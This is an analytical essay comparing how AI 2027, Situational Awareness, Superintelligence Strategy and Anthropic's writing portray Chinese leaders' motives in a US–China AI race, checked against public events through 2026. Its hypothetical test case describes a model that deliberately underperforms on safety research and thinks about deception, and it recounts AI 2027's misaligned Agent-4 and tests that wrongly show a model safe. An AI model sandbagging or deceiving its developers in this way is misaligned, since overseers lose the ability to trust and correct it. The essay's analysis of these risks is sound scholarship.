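In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. It might bargain, or it might distrust any offer and speed up its own AI development. To illustrate what that choice depends on, suppose (with invented numbers) that a Chinese leader values winning at 1, defeat at 0.3 and catastrophe at 0. An American offer is worth 0.7 to him if the Americans keep their word and 0.3, the same as defeat, if they don't.

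| | America far ahead | Nearly level |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning if he hurries | 20% | 50% |
| Chance of catastrophe if he hurries | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of defeat if he hurries | 60% | 30% |
| Value of hurrying | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Trust he needs before he accepts the offer | Above 20% | Above about 73% |

If his trust in America stays the same, a larger American lead makes him more willing to accept, as Anthropic claims. But what America does to get ahead may also reduce his trust. Suppose he thinks there is an 80% chance that America is being honest when the countries are nearly level, but years of sanctions cut that to 15% by the time America is far ahead. He would then sign when the countries are nearly level but refuse once he is losing.

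Ding makes this objection about chip controls. He welcomes Anthropic's wish for safety talks but thinks tighter controls will undermine cooperation, especially if governments later need devices on the chips to check that everyone is keeping an agreement. He accepts that the controls may still be worthwhile. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society raised the problem from Beijing's side in comments to the Associated Press. She asked, if America wants China's help with safety while restricting its compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

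Amodei's essay would lower a Chinese leader's trust further. Amodei wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also raises the possibility that people can't accept autocracy at all once powerful AI exists, which would leave the Party no future to bargain for. Aschenbrenner at least proposed a promise not to interfere in China's affairs. *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter to Singapore's The Straits Times, calls it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei labelled it a "grave danger".

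Anthropic's argument also leaves out how a lead would affect Americans. In *AI 2027*, the President rejects China's offer because he is winning. Donald Trump sounded similar in September. When calls grew for his administration to slow AI down, he replied that America was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", ABC News reported.

China's conduct so far doesn't settle the matter. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in August an account linked to the state broadcaster said America must show that its AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" talks. These terms suggest that China is willing to bargain but not ready to concede much. China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's September essay by condemning "fearmongering" and calling on everyone to work together.

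There is some sign that Chinese engineers feel distrustful and rushed. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his own work within a year. Liu feels he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", because other companies would carry on without him. He doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the best AI cheap and open to everyone. But he is one engineer, and his views are weak evidence of what the Party would do in a negotiation.

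China might also see no need to bargain or hurry. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese plan that some observers call "fast follow". China would spend ten years catching up in chips, rely on its strength in applying AI, and use smuggling and theft to keep its models only one or two years behind, the same gap as Anthropic's 12 to 24 months. Leaders who had planned for that gap might feel little pressure to offer concessions, at least until they saw an intelligence explosion coming.

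It's also unclear that America can get such a lead. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two or three months, down from between 12 and 14, even though America tightened its controls over that period. Anthropic blames loopholes and copying, which may be right, but the gap could also have shrunk because controls don't work very well. In that case, America would lose trust by trying and gain no leverage.

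China Books Review's *Before parity* recommends that America not rush to exploit a temporary lead. It also advises against offering cooperation too early, because China's record of hacking makes it hard for Americans to trust Beijing on AI safety.

### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic sells access to its models, and Chinese companies sell or give away cheaper ones, so limits on Chinese chips and copying would help its business. Liu Shaoshan, a director at the Shenzhen Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, suggested this motive in *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026), and People's Daily Online made the accusation in the headline of *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Liang and Hu (2026), in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, complain that the May paper called for tougher measures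 instead of dialogue. This is a little unfair, since the paper supports talks on safety. American critics also accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract, The Decoder reported.

Some of what Anthropic does costs it money. Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) said the company was the only leading AI developer to refuse service to majority-Chinese-owned firms anywhere in the world. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for compulsory testing of powerful models and a government power to block their release, and both measures would apply to Claude. When supporters of open models accused Anthropic of turning the Trump administration against them, Amodei replied that he objected to selling chips to China, not to open models.

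Anthropic dismisses Chinese officials who call export controls futile, because it thinks they are probably trying to influence American policy. They may be, but the controls could still be futile. Likewise, Anthropic could be right about the Party even though it stands to gain from saying so. People with no stake in the company can check its figures on chips and safety tests. Nobody can yet check how the Party would behave if it fell two years behind, so readers have more reason to keep the company's interest in mind on that question.

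## What evidence do the authors give for these motives?

Anthropic and the other authors give good evidence of what China can do, but almost none on whether its leaders fear losing control of AI. Where they describe those leaders' motives, none of them quotes a Chinese leader on that danger. Nobody outside China's leadership can check how it would act if China fell two years behind in AI.

| Claim about China | Who makes it | What they offer in support |
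|---|---|---|
| The Party will go all out for AGI once it understands it | Aschenbrenner | An expectation that Washington will react the same way |
| The Party might abuse superintelligence | Aschenbrenner | Its record, from Mao to Xinjiang and Hong Kong |
| The General Secretary distrusts software companies | Kokotajlo and colleagues | A note about state investment in chips |
| He becomes afraid of misalignment | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Nothing |
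| China considers war rather than be left behind | Kokotajlo and colleagues | *Superintelligence Strategy* |
| China would not let America build superintelligence unopposed | Hendrycks and colleagues | A theory of how states behave, and Western history |
| The Party badly wants to lead in AI | Anthropic | Tens of billions of dollars of state spending |
| China's military hopes AI will help it overtake America's | Anthropic | The views of Chinese strategists, and purchases of AI |
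| The Party is the likeliest to build a tyranny with AI | Amodei | China's AI industry, its form of government and its surveillance of Uyghurs |

### Chips and spies

*AI 2027* is most carefully sourced on hardware. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 China has the equivalent of 3 million H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip), twice as many as a year earlier. They attribute 450,000 of the increase to smuggling, 800,000 to Huawei and 250,000 to legal imports, and cite a think tank's study of smuggling and press reports on the chips. For espionage, they cite an Economist article on how China recruits spies among its diaspora.

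Aschenbrenner is similarly careful about China's capability. He uses the price of Huawei's chip, about $17,000, to work out how much more China would have to pay for computing power. He also cites a Chinese national whom American prosecutors charged with stealing secrets from Google, apparently including chip designs.

State funding for China's chip industry appears as evidence in three of the texts. Kokotajlo and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues both cite Reuters on a $47.5 billion fund, and Anthropic mentions the series of funds it belongs to. The money shows that Beijing very much wants its own chips, but a government could want them for phones, cars and missiles, or because it doesn't trust America to keep selling them. The $47.5 billion fund is the third in the series, and Anthropic points out that Beijing started the series years before America restricted chip exports, so the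 policy is older than the contest these authors describe.

### Chinese voices

Anthropic cites more Chinese people than the other authors do. It reports that Chinese military strategists expect "intelligentization" (the use of AI throughout the armed forces) to help China's military catch up with America's and eventually pass it. It also reports that executives at leading Chinese laboratories worry that a shortage of computing power will leave them further behind, and it cites a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who compared Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to a Gatling gun and China to someone still sharpening swords.

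Anthropic doesn't name these people, but their remarks are believable and fit a single motive, fear of being weaker than America. Someone could feel that fear whether or not they thought AI might escape human control.

Anthropic also trusts Chinese executives who complain that export controls hurt them, but not Chinese officials who call the controls futile. This is partly reasonable, because an executive who says he can't get enough chips is admitting a weakness. But he also has a motive to complain, since doing so might help get the controls lifted.

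The paper mentions Chinese fear of AI only once, when it concedes that more researchers and policy experts in China now worry about safety. It doesn't consider whether Party leaders worry too. This omission matters because the remark may be the paper's most relevant sentence for judging attitudes to catastrophic risk.

Anthropic also mentions the AI+ Initiative, Beijing's programme for spreading AI through the economy and the state. A government programme is better evidence of official priorities than an anonymous executive, but this one concerns how widely China uses AI, so it doesn't show whether Beijing wants to be first to superintelligence.

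Aschenbrenner's chapter on China gives one Chinese leader's opinion of AI, in a footnote. He writes that the Premier seems to have become worried about Chinese developers' heavy reliance on American open-source models, which is again a fear of depending on America. The chapter contains no statement about AI risk from any Chinese source.

### American evidence about Chinese leaders

None of the 52 works in Hendrycks and colleagues' bibliography is a Chinese government document. One is a talk given at an event in China, the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, but the speaker was Rich Sutton, a Western computer scientist who thinks people shouldn't resist handing control to AI.

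Hendrycks and colleagues predict that China would not "sit idle" while America built superintelligence. The closest source they cite is a 2024 proposal for an American "Manhattan Project" to build it, from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The proposal shows that some influential Americans want to race. It may well have alarmed Chinese officials, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't report any reaction from them.

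Their examples of preventive attack are Western too. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes to stop the rise of the Soviet Union, and American officials in the early 1960s seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. As evidence that leaders might gamble with human extinction, they cite "Better dead than Red", a slogan of Western anti-communists. The people who used it may have said they would risk more than any government would.

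The 1960s case only partly supports the argument by Hendrycks and colleagues. It shows that a superpower frightened by a rival's weapon will consider sabotage, but the Americans held back, and China tested its bomb in 1964. If the argument requires Chinese leaders to be willing to attack an American AI project, the best historical parallel doesn't show that they would be.

China's side of the case is even harder to reconcile with MAIM, which depends on threats of sabotage working. China was poor, but it kept working on a decisive weapon while a much stronger country considered destroying the programme. Chinese leaders may not have known how serious the danger was. If they did, the episode suggests that such threats don't easily stop them.

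Hendrycks and colleagues mention one example of Chinese restraint. They say that Washington, out of self-preservation, has worked with Moscow and with Beijing on weapons of mass destruction. They give no reference for this, but it is the historical example in their paper that bears most directly on whether Beijing would accept limits.

The authors rely mostly on their theory that governments compete mainly for security. They cite Graham Allison's work on wars between rising and established powers, and James Fearon's on why rational states fight. This is legitimate evidence, because we should expect to learn something about China's government from a theory that has explained the behavior of many others.

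However, it treats all governments alike, so it can't show whether Chinese leaders are more cautious than American ones. It also can't show whether Chinese leaders expect superintelligence to be decisive, and we would need evidence from China to know that.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also give better sources for American attitudes than for Chinese ones. When their fictional President decides to beat China outright, a note in *AI 2027* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen recommending that strategy. They support their claim that people in AI have long discussed whether a few individuals could use it to take over the world with an email from Ilya Sutskever, then of OpenAI, that came out in a lawsuit. Even the sentence in which the Party starts to "feel the AGI" links to an article about OpenAI's chief scientist.

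American executives post their opinions online, and their lawsuits against each other make some of their emails public, but the Politburo's emails don't come out this way. As a result, the Americans in the story resemble real people, while the Chinese leaders are closer to a guess about what anyone would do in their position.

*AI 2027* also takes some of its evidence from the other two works. For the spies inside OpenBrain, it links to Aschenbrenner's chapter on security and a BBC report. For China's willingness to consider war, it links to *Superintelligence Strategy*, which relies on the theory and history described above. The similar portrayals of Beijing in all three works therefore provide less independent evidence than they seem to.

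### The General Secretary's state of mind

Kokotajlo and colleagues attach one note to the General Secretary's suspicion of software companies. It adds that the Party, by contrast, had been trying hard to speed up its chip industry, and links to the Reuters report on the chip fund. This is consistent with a leader who prefers manufacturing to software, but also with one who likes both. His later fear of misalignment has no note. The notes around the Party's wishful thinking about DeepCent-1 explain how unsettled alignment research is, but not why the Party would believe in a quick fix.

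None of the 21 appendices is about Chinese leaders. The supplements include a forecast of the goals an AI might develop, but no forecast of governments' goals.

The writers describe their method quite fully. They started from the present, asked what would happen next, and wrote one period after another until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started over, many times. They also did background research, interviewed experts and extrapolated trends. Kokotajlo and colleagues received comments from dozens of specialists in AI and in governance, some of whom may know Chinese politics well.

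Computing power can be extrapolated from years of figures, but there are no such figures for a leader's fears. Redrafting is also of limited help with motives. It removes events that contradict each other, but it doesn't remove a motive that fits the plot, whether or not the real General Secretary has it.

The team also cites its impressive forecasting record. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of what AI would be like by 2026 was shockingly accurate, according to a review of the team's work in Inference Magazine. But the reviewer is praising predictions of what AI can do, and someone can make those very well without knowing much about the Politburo. The review also suggests that *AI 2027* can be read as speculative fiction that grew out of the AI laboratories' intellectual world. If so, it probably portrays Chinese leaders as thinking much like people in San Francisco.

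The roughly 25 tabletop exercises behind *AI 2027* are harder to assess. Steven Adler describes a similar one, held after the scenario came out, in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Of about a dozen participants, two played the US President and his chief of staff, one represented the entire AI safety community, and Adler played a rogue AI.

Such a game can expose pressures that a writer working alone would miss, because the other players do things the writer hadn't planned. If whoever plays China keeps asking for a treaty when China is behind, being behind probably encourages China to seek one. But players bring their own ideas of what a Chinese leader fears, so a player's decision that the General Secretary is terrified of misalignment is evidence about Chinese leaders only if the player has some special knowledge of Beijing.

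### What theft and repression can tell us

Chinese espionage is real, and it shows that China wants to catch up. A cautious government would also want to catch up, so a willingness to steal a dangerous AI doesn't show that the Chinese government is careless about the danger.

Stealing an American model would be only weak evidence that Chinese leaders are reckless about losing control of AI. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose we initially think they are equally likely to be cautious or reckless. Cautious leaders would steal the model 90% of the time, and reckless ones 95% of the time. If they steal it, the probability that they are reckless rises from 50% to about 51%.

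Suppose instead that Beijing held back a powerful model for months because it had failed a safety test. If cautious leaders do that 30% of the time and reckless ones 5%, the delay would raise the probability that Beijing's leaders are cautious from 50% to about 86%. One such delay would be stronger evidence of their attitude to risk than a long list of thefts.

Anthropic comes closest to giving evidence for these motives with its figures on how few Chinese laboratories publish safety tests, since careless developers are more likely than careful ones to publish nothing. But the figures don't show what the Party would do if its own experts told it that a model was dangerous.

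A government that steals from a nuclear-armed rival accepts some chance of retaliation. But a leader who is willing to risk getting caught may still be cautious about an AI that might kill him.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both use the Party's record of repression to support a different conclusion, about what the Party would do with an AI that obeyed it. Aschenbrenner lists the tens of millions of deaths under Mao, the million Uyghurs in camps, the crushing of Hong Kong, the censorship of private messages and the threats to Taiwan. Amodei relies partly on the same record when he ranks the Party as the greatest danger. Their inference is sound for an obedient AI, because a government that has built a surveillance state with human police would probably want a more effective one.

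Neither of them claims that repression proves recklessness about misalignment, but readers might infer it. The strongest argument for this is that a regime that has caused so many deaths must place little value on human life, and so would risk everyone's. But those leaders were risking other people's lives, whereas an AI out of control could kill or depose the leaders themselves. Rulers who go to such lengths to stay in power have more reason than most to fear that. Mao, who died in 1976, was also responsible for much of the death toll, and that part is weak evidence about how his successors think.

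Censorship is a better reason for worry. If officials are afraid to report bad news, a General Secretary may hear too late, or never, that a model failed its tests. China could then run a high risk of catastrophe even if its leader would have been horrified to know about it. Since the cause would be missing information rather than a willingness to take risks, foreigners might be able to help by sharing what they know.

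Military spending is also poor evidence of recklessness. Anthropic reports that the Chinese armed forces are buying DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. But Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states adopt AI weapons and carefully bring AI into military command. If buying military AI showed that a government was indifferent to catastrophe, the same would be true of the US government.

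### When is it fair to make up a motive?

Kokotajlo and colleagues can reply that a scenario has to give its characters motives, and that they openly admitted to guessing. This is a good defence, because nobody could document what a General Secretary will feel in November 2027. *AI 2027* has no source for its American President's private worries either. If every thought needed a citation, nobody could write scenarios, and governments would go on making the same guesses without writing them down.

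The defence covers the General Secretary's fear of misalignment, which was a prediction, but not his hopes for manufacturing. In the scenario, by mid-2026 he "had long dreamed" of a future in manufacturing, and most of that time had already passed when Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. This is close to a claim about the man who actually held the office, and they could have looked for speeches or policies to support it.

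Anthropic likewise calls its two futures hypothetical. But it also says that the Party is now highly motivated to make China the leading AI power, and it recommends American policies partly for that reason. This claim therefore needs evidence about the Party's aims, which state spending on AI and chips only partly provides.

Hendrycks and colleagues are inconsistent about whether MAIM already exists. They write in their abstract that it "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers, but in an appendix that it may soon exist. Theory may be enough to support the forecast, but to show that China would sabotage an American project today, they would need some evidence of what Chinese officials now believe and plan.

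A made-up motive also does less harm if the author shows what would happen without it. The two endings of *AI 2027* diverge because an American committee votes differently, and Anthropic's two futures diverge because Washington chooses different policies. Neither pair shows how Chinese leaders with different motives would act if the American choices stayed the same. Hendrycks and colleagues do slightly better, because their diagram of what might follow an American Manhattan Project includes a path on which nobody sabotages the project, though they think extreme escalation is the typical result.

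Kokotajlo and colleagues say they would love to see more scenarios, especially from people who disagree with them. A useful one would keep OpenBrain's decisions the same but give China a leader who either feared AI from the start or never believed the warnings. If the ending stayed the same, the lack of any source for the General Secretary's thinking would matter much less.

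## Where do the portrayals disagree?

The texts are hard to compare because they put Chinese leaders in different situations, so it helps to consider what each implies about the same invented case. Suppose China's best model is two months behind America's. Chinese researchers find that adding random noise to the model makes it better at some safety research, as if it had been deliberately doing the work badly. They also find signs that it thinks about deception during tasks that don't call for it. They report this to the General Secretary, and he believes them.

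In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, Americans find evidence of this kind in an American model. The General Secretary could keep racing, seek a pause, order a quick fix, threaten to sabotage the American project or accept American terms.

### Two months behind

Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness never shows a Chinese leader being warned of catastrophic AI risk, so his response has to be inferred from the essay's general argument. He would keep racing. In the essay, a country makes room for caution by giving up some of its lead, either by delaying or by moving much of its computing power from improving AI to making it safe. Aschenbrenner thinks a two-month lead would leave America "no margin at all for safety", and a country two months behind would have even less. The leader might also consider an attack, since a footnote predicts "a big incentive" to disable rival clusters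 before anyone gains an insurmountable lead. He wouldn't accept American terms yet, because he could still hope to win.

In *AI 2027*, if the General Secretary had direct evidence that China's own model was misaligned, he would probably ask for a pause and, if America refused, order a quick fix and carry on. This prediction combines the two endings, neither of which quite matches that situation. The researchers who frighten him in November 2027 present "a case for misalignment", but Kokotajlo and colleagues don't say whether it concerns China's own model. In January 2028, DeepCent suspects its model mainly because OpenBrain's turned out to be misaligned, and hopes its existing tests, perhaps behavioural tests and basic lie detectors, will show whether the quick fix worked. Leaders with direct evidence might be harder to reassure, but if the warning signs disappeared after the fix, they might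 well relax, as OpenBrain's leaders do in the race ending.

The Chinese leaders in *Superintelligence Strategy* would threaten to sabotage American AI projects out of fear of American domination, even without evidence that their own model is dangerous. That evidence gives them another reason, because an American model built in a similar way might be just as dangerous. But it also puts their own project at risk, because Hendrycks and colleagues say a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes its project "poses an unacceptable risk". The General Secretary would therefore want to show Washington the evidence to persuade the Americans to stop, but he would also want to hide it to protect his data centres.

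Whether he would halt his own project is less clear. Without coordination between countries, Hendrycks and colleagues expect the decision to depend on how likely a government thinks a loss of control is. They call losing control "highly likely and the default" if AIs take over AI research at full speed, so a leader who would accept at most a 20% risk should stop if he agreed with them.

Neither Anthropic nor Amodei predicts what a General Secretary with evidence of catastrophic AI risk would do. In the closer of Anthropic's two futures, China is a few months behind, and Anthropic warns that such a race could make companies skip safety checks and governments reluctant to regulate. But companies that skip checks may never find evidence of the danger, whereas this leader already has it. For Washington in a similar position, Amodei proposes compulsory tests that would cover the risk of losing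 control of AI. His January essay also allows that much more drastic action may become justified given "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger", which the General Secretary may now have.

None of the texts shows a Chinese leader accepting American terms while China is only two months behind. The closest is *AI 2027*, in which the General Secretary offers concessions in return for a pause that would also bind America.

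| Text | Main motive | Risk awareness | Risk tolerance | Readiness for a treaty | What would change Chinese behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | National power and the Party's survival | Arrives together with awareness of AI's power | High in a close race, as in America | Low until America has clearly won | A large American lead |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Security | Assumed, as for any government | Possibly a double-digit chance of losing control | Only with checks and the threat of force | Threats of sabotage, then inspections |
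| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Fear of being left behind | Late, but strong in the race ending | High if stopping means stopping alone | High when behind | An American agreement to slow down |
| Anthropic | Leading the world in AI | Growing among experts; no answer for leaders | No answer | Best when America is far ahead | Less computing power and a large American lead |

### If China were ahead

None of the four texts shows Chinese leaders deciding what to do when China is two months ahead and its researchers bring them the same evidence.

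Four of the scenarios don't show whether China would slow down if it were ahead. In introducing its paper, Anthropic warns of Chinese companies "even overtaking America", but in the scenario itself they are still a few months behind. In *AI 2027*, China never does better than a tie. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that an invasion of Taiwan would cut off the West's supply of AI chips and give China a decisive advantage, but they don't discuss whether it would then slow down. Aschenbrenner imagines a less cautious China reaching superintelligence first and a dictator using it to make his rule permanent, but he doesn't say whether anyone in Beijing might want to stop beforehand.

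In the AI Futures Project's later scenario about competing AIs, China leads for a few weeks, but its leaders show no interest in pausing their own work.

In *AI 2027*, Americans rather than Chinese leaders decide whether to slow down. OpenBrain is two months ahead when its researchers report that Agent-4 may be misaligned. The committee votes 6–4 to carry on in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the race ending is more likely, so they would presumably expect a close vote in China too, probably for carrying on, if its leaders behaved like American ones. Public anger helped persuade the Americans to slow down, and the Party would face less of it. But the Party is so anxious about control that it might be quicker to shut down an AI that was deceiving it.

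China's position in the race makes its leaders' motives hard to read. A leader who asks for a pause while behind may fear AI, or he may just want the Americans to stop. If he offered one while ahead, fear of AI would be a much more likely explanation, though he might also fear an American attack. In *AI 2027*, China wants a pause only when it is behind or level, so readers can't tell how much of its interest comes from fear of AI.

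*AI 2027* also makes the Americans look worse than they might in a fair comparison, because they have to decide whether to give up a lead, while the Chinese ask for a pause that would mostly set back the other side. It is therefore poor evidence that Chinese leaders are more cautious than American ones. But none of these texts supports the claim that China would never stop if it were winning, either.

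*Superintelligence Strategy* applies its arguments to every government, so they can also be read with the roles reversed. America would threaten the Chinese project, and China would hold back if it believed the threat. We could not infer from that restraint what Chinese leaders thought of their researchers' warning.

### Does ambition or insecurity drive China?

Anthropic describes a Party that is "highly motivated" to make China the leading AI power and would use that position for repression and military advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues say states compete to protect themselves and "not from a desire for dominance". The General Secretary in *AI 2027* is closer to the second description, since hawks have to talk him into the race. Aschenbrenner's account combines elements of both. He says the Party "explicitly seeks a China-centric world order", but he thinks anyone would struggle to resist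 the power superintelligence offers.

While China is behind, an ambitious government and a frightened one will both try to catch up. The frightened one may even seek dominance, because no rival could then threaten it. The two would differ more if China could count on staying level with its rivals. That should satisfy a government that only wants to be safe, but not one that wants to lead the world.

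The texts disagree about what would happen if neither superpower gained a clear lead. Hendrycks and colleagues consider rough equality stable, at least if each side can sabotage any attempt by the other to pull ahead. Anthropic presents near-equality as the bad future, in which the Party becomes more dangerous to other countries.

The portrayals also disagree about whether a large American lead in AI would deter China from aggression or give it a reason to attack. In Anthropic's good scenario, America is 12 to 24 months ahead, which Anthropic calls "a powerful deterrent to aggression". But Hendrycks and colleagues write that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities".

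Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that they mean a bid for total dominance, which a company with better commercial models isn't making. That would remove some of the conflict. But in Anthropic's good future, the American lead is still growing and AI has the abilities of a "country of geniuses". The Chinese government in *Superintelligence Strategy* would surely find that alarming, whatever Americans said they intended.

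### Does fear lead to restraint?

Aschenbrenner expects rivalry to override fear of misalignment, while the General Secretary in *AI 2027* is so frightened that he begs for a treaty. The disagreement is narrower when a leader would have to stop alone, because both texts suggest that a frightened leader will carry on if his rival does.

The portrayals differ more over whether a treaty would hold. Aschenbrenner thinks the temptation to cheat would be too great, and points out that climate treaties have been hard enough, although climate change is a "dramatically easier" problem. But the same leader could beg for a treaty and then cheat on it. *AI 2040*, the sequel to *AI 2027*, assumes roughly this, since China signs and then cheats. *AI 2040* argues that cheating would take too long to be worthwhile, whereas Aschenbrenner fears that a secret head start of a few months could be enough. This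 disagreement is mainly about technology, so studying Chinese leaders won't settle it.

The portrayals also disagree less about recklessness than they seem to. Both Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks et al. blame it on a close race rather than on a fixed trait of Chinese leaders. Hendrycks et al. fear that officials under pressure would gamble with human survival, but hope that the same governments could later build superintelligence slowly together, during a period of economic growth and better relations. They imagine this project having joint supervision, a low tolerance for risk and an agreement to share the benefits.

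A harder disagreement is whether leaders could rely on the evidence they have. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest letting AIs inspect a rival's data centres and report only whether the rival is keeping the rules, so that human inspectors don't learn its secrets. In *AI 2027*, China's tests of its own AI wrongly indicate that it is safe. If inspections can go wrong in the same way, a leader who was rightly afraid might become falsely confident and stop being careful while the danger was as great as ever.

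### Is Beijing or Washington the obstacle?

The portrayals disagree about what stands in the way of cooperation between the US and China. Anthropic treats Beijing as the government that needs persuading, and wants the US to have a large lead so that it has leverage. In *AI 2027*, Washington is the main obstacle because it rejects China's overtures. Aschenbrenner blames the situation more than he blames either government, because each would fear that the other was about to pull ahead suddenly. Hendrycks and colleagues also blame mutual suspicion.

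Different assumptions about the American lead explain much of the disagreement. Anthropic and Aschenbrenner emphasise that a bigger lead gives Chinese leaders more reason to bargain, but *AI 2027* shows that it also gives Americans less reason to do so. When the two countries are level in that scenario, in December 2027, neither wants to appear to be giving in. The main obstacle to a deal could therefore be Beijing at one point in the race and Washington a few months later.

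The portrayals still contradict each other about how Americans would act. Aschenbrenner assumes that an American government on the point of winning would offer China a generous deal. In *AI 2027*, the President's AI tells him in February 2028 that a compromise could give each side most of what it wants and reduce the risk of war. It also thinks that more time would make the next generation of AI safer to build. He decides to try to win instead. If Kokotajlo and colleagues are right about him, a larger American lead won't produce a treaty, even if Chinese leaders are willing to sign one.

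Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that if America began treating advanced AI chips like nuclear material, China might do the same, because neither country wants terrorists to get them. Washington could therefore change Chinese behaviour on this narrower problem by going first, a possibility that the arguments about leverage leave out.

### What the texts share

All four texts start with China behind in the AI race and mostly treat it as a single decision-maker. *AI 2027* is a partial exception because it includes Chinese hawks and doves, but it doesn't name them or assign them to ministries, and it never shows a DeepCent executive arguing with a minister. Its American side includes worried researchers, ambitious executives, a divided committee and a Congress that issues subpoenas.

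Anthropic distinguishes China's worried researchers from the Party, but doesn't consider whether anyone in the Party agrees with them. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out disagreement among leaders, because their theory explains what states do by the threats they face. Amodei asks readers to imagine advising "a major state" about a country of AI geniuses, and expects a competent adviser to warn that it is perhaps the worst security threat in a century. He doesn't consider that a finance minister or a general might give the head of state different advice.

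The test case makes the same simplification, because the researchers reach the General Secretary directly and he believes them. In practice, DeepCent's managers might hold back the researchers' report to protect their project, or the army might insist on keeping a model it had come to rely on. Security officials might want to switch the model off because they couldn't control it, and another company might exaggerate the problem in the hope of taking over. China could then keep racing under a leader who would have stopped if he had seen the report.

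## Does the public record on China support the portrayals?

Nobody outside the Party's leadership knows which warnings reach Xi Jinping, the General Secretary, but much of what he and his government say and do about AI is public. By December 2026, that record extended well past the month in which China's leader joins the race in *AI 2027*, and it covered three meetings that year between Xi and Donald Trump. It is fairly informative about whether China was racing to superintelligence, but much less so about how much its leaders fear losing control of AI.

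### The awakening due in mid-2026

Of the four texts, only *AI 2027* gives a date for the Chinese leadership's change of mind. In the scenario, the General Secretary gives in to the hawks in mid-2026 and starts to bring China's AI companies together.

| | *AI 2027*, from mid-2026 | China by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The leader | Stops resisting a big push on AI | Had promoted AI since at least 2018 |
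| Companies | Share ideas, then merge their best researchers under DeepCent | Separate laboratories, some of which give their models away |
| Chips | Over 80% of new AI chips go to one site | Spread among companies, some of which rent chips abroad |
| Main site | A huge, guarded data centre at the Tianwan nuclear plant | No publicly known equivalent |

The leader's reluctance in *AI 2027* looked doubtful even when the story came out in April 2025. In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Xi led a Politburo study session on AI the following year. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, reports that Premier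 Li Qiang and Xi both invited DeepSeek's chief executive to meet them in the weeks that followed. Those invitations fit poorly with the story's portrayal of a leader who distrusts software companies.

Kokotajlo and colleagues could answer that the General Secretary in their scenario resists a race to AGI specifically. If so, Xi may still be resisting one too. In April 2025 he told the Politburo that China's AI should be self-reliant and geared to practical applications. A State Council plan that August set a target for take-up of AI agents and smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In October the Party's Central Committee, in its recommendations for the next five-year plan, called for China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's use in industry. These ambitious aims support Anthropic's claim that the Party badly wants to lead in AI, but China could achieve all of them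 without building superintelligence.

The companies haven't merged either. In July 2026, when the fictional laboratories would have been starting to share ideas with one another, Moonshot publicly released the weights of Kimi K3. A government assembling a secret national project would be unlikely to let one of its best companies do that. The openness could end, though, if Chinese models catch up with their rivals, because releasing them would then give away more of an advantage.

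The H200, made by the American company Nvidia, is the most advanced AI chip that China can buy under licence. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC in November 2026 that there had been "a paucity of orders" for it because the Chinese were trying to build their own. Leaders who believed that the next year or two would settle the balance of power would presumably want every chip they could get. Passing up good foreign chips to help domestic manufacturers makes more sense if China's leaders expect the contest to last for decades.

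Bessent was defending his government's chip policy, so he had a reason to play down Chinese demand. Chinese companies can also get better chips than the H200 by smuggling them or renting them abroad. But the renting is evidence against a nationalised project, because a secret programme would want to avoid using computers that a foreign owner could inspect or switch off. The US Commerce Department moved to restrict such rentals in the same week as Bessent's interview.

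The new restrictions will test part of *AI 2027*, in which China pools its chips partly because they are scarce. If the scenario is right about the pressures on Beijing, losing access to foreign data centres should push China towards centralising.

The public record can't rule out that a small secret programme already exists. A programme that took most of the country's new chips would be much harder to hide, because laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot would struggle to train anything. The awakening that Kokotajlo and colleagues described for mid-2026 almost certainly didn't happen on time. Events have looked more like the gradual competition that Mazarr says Chinese experts expect.

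### Is the race an American story?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, goes further in his 2026 chapter "The most dangerous fiction". He concludes that the narrative that China is racing America to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

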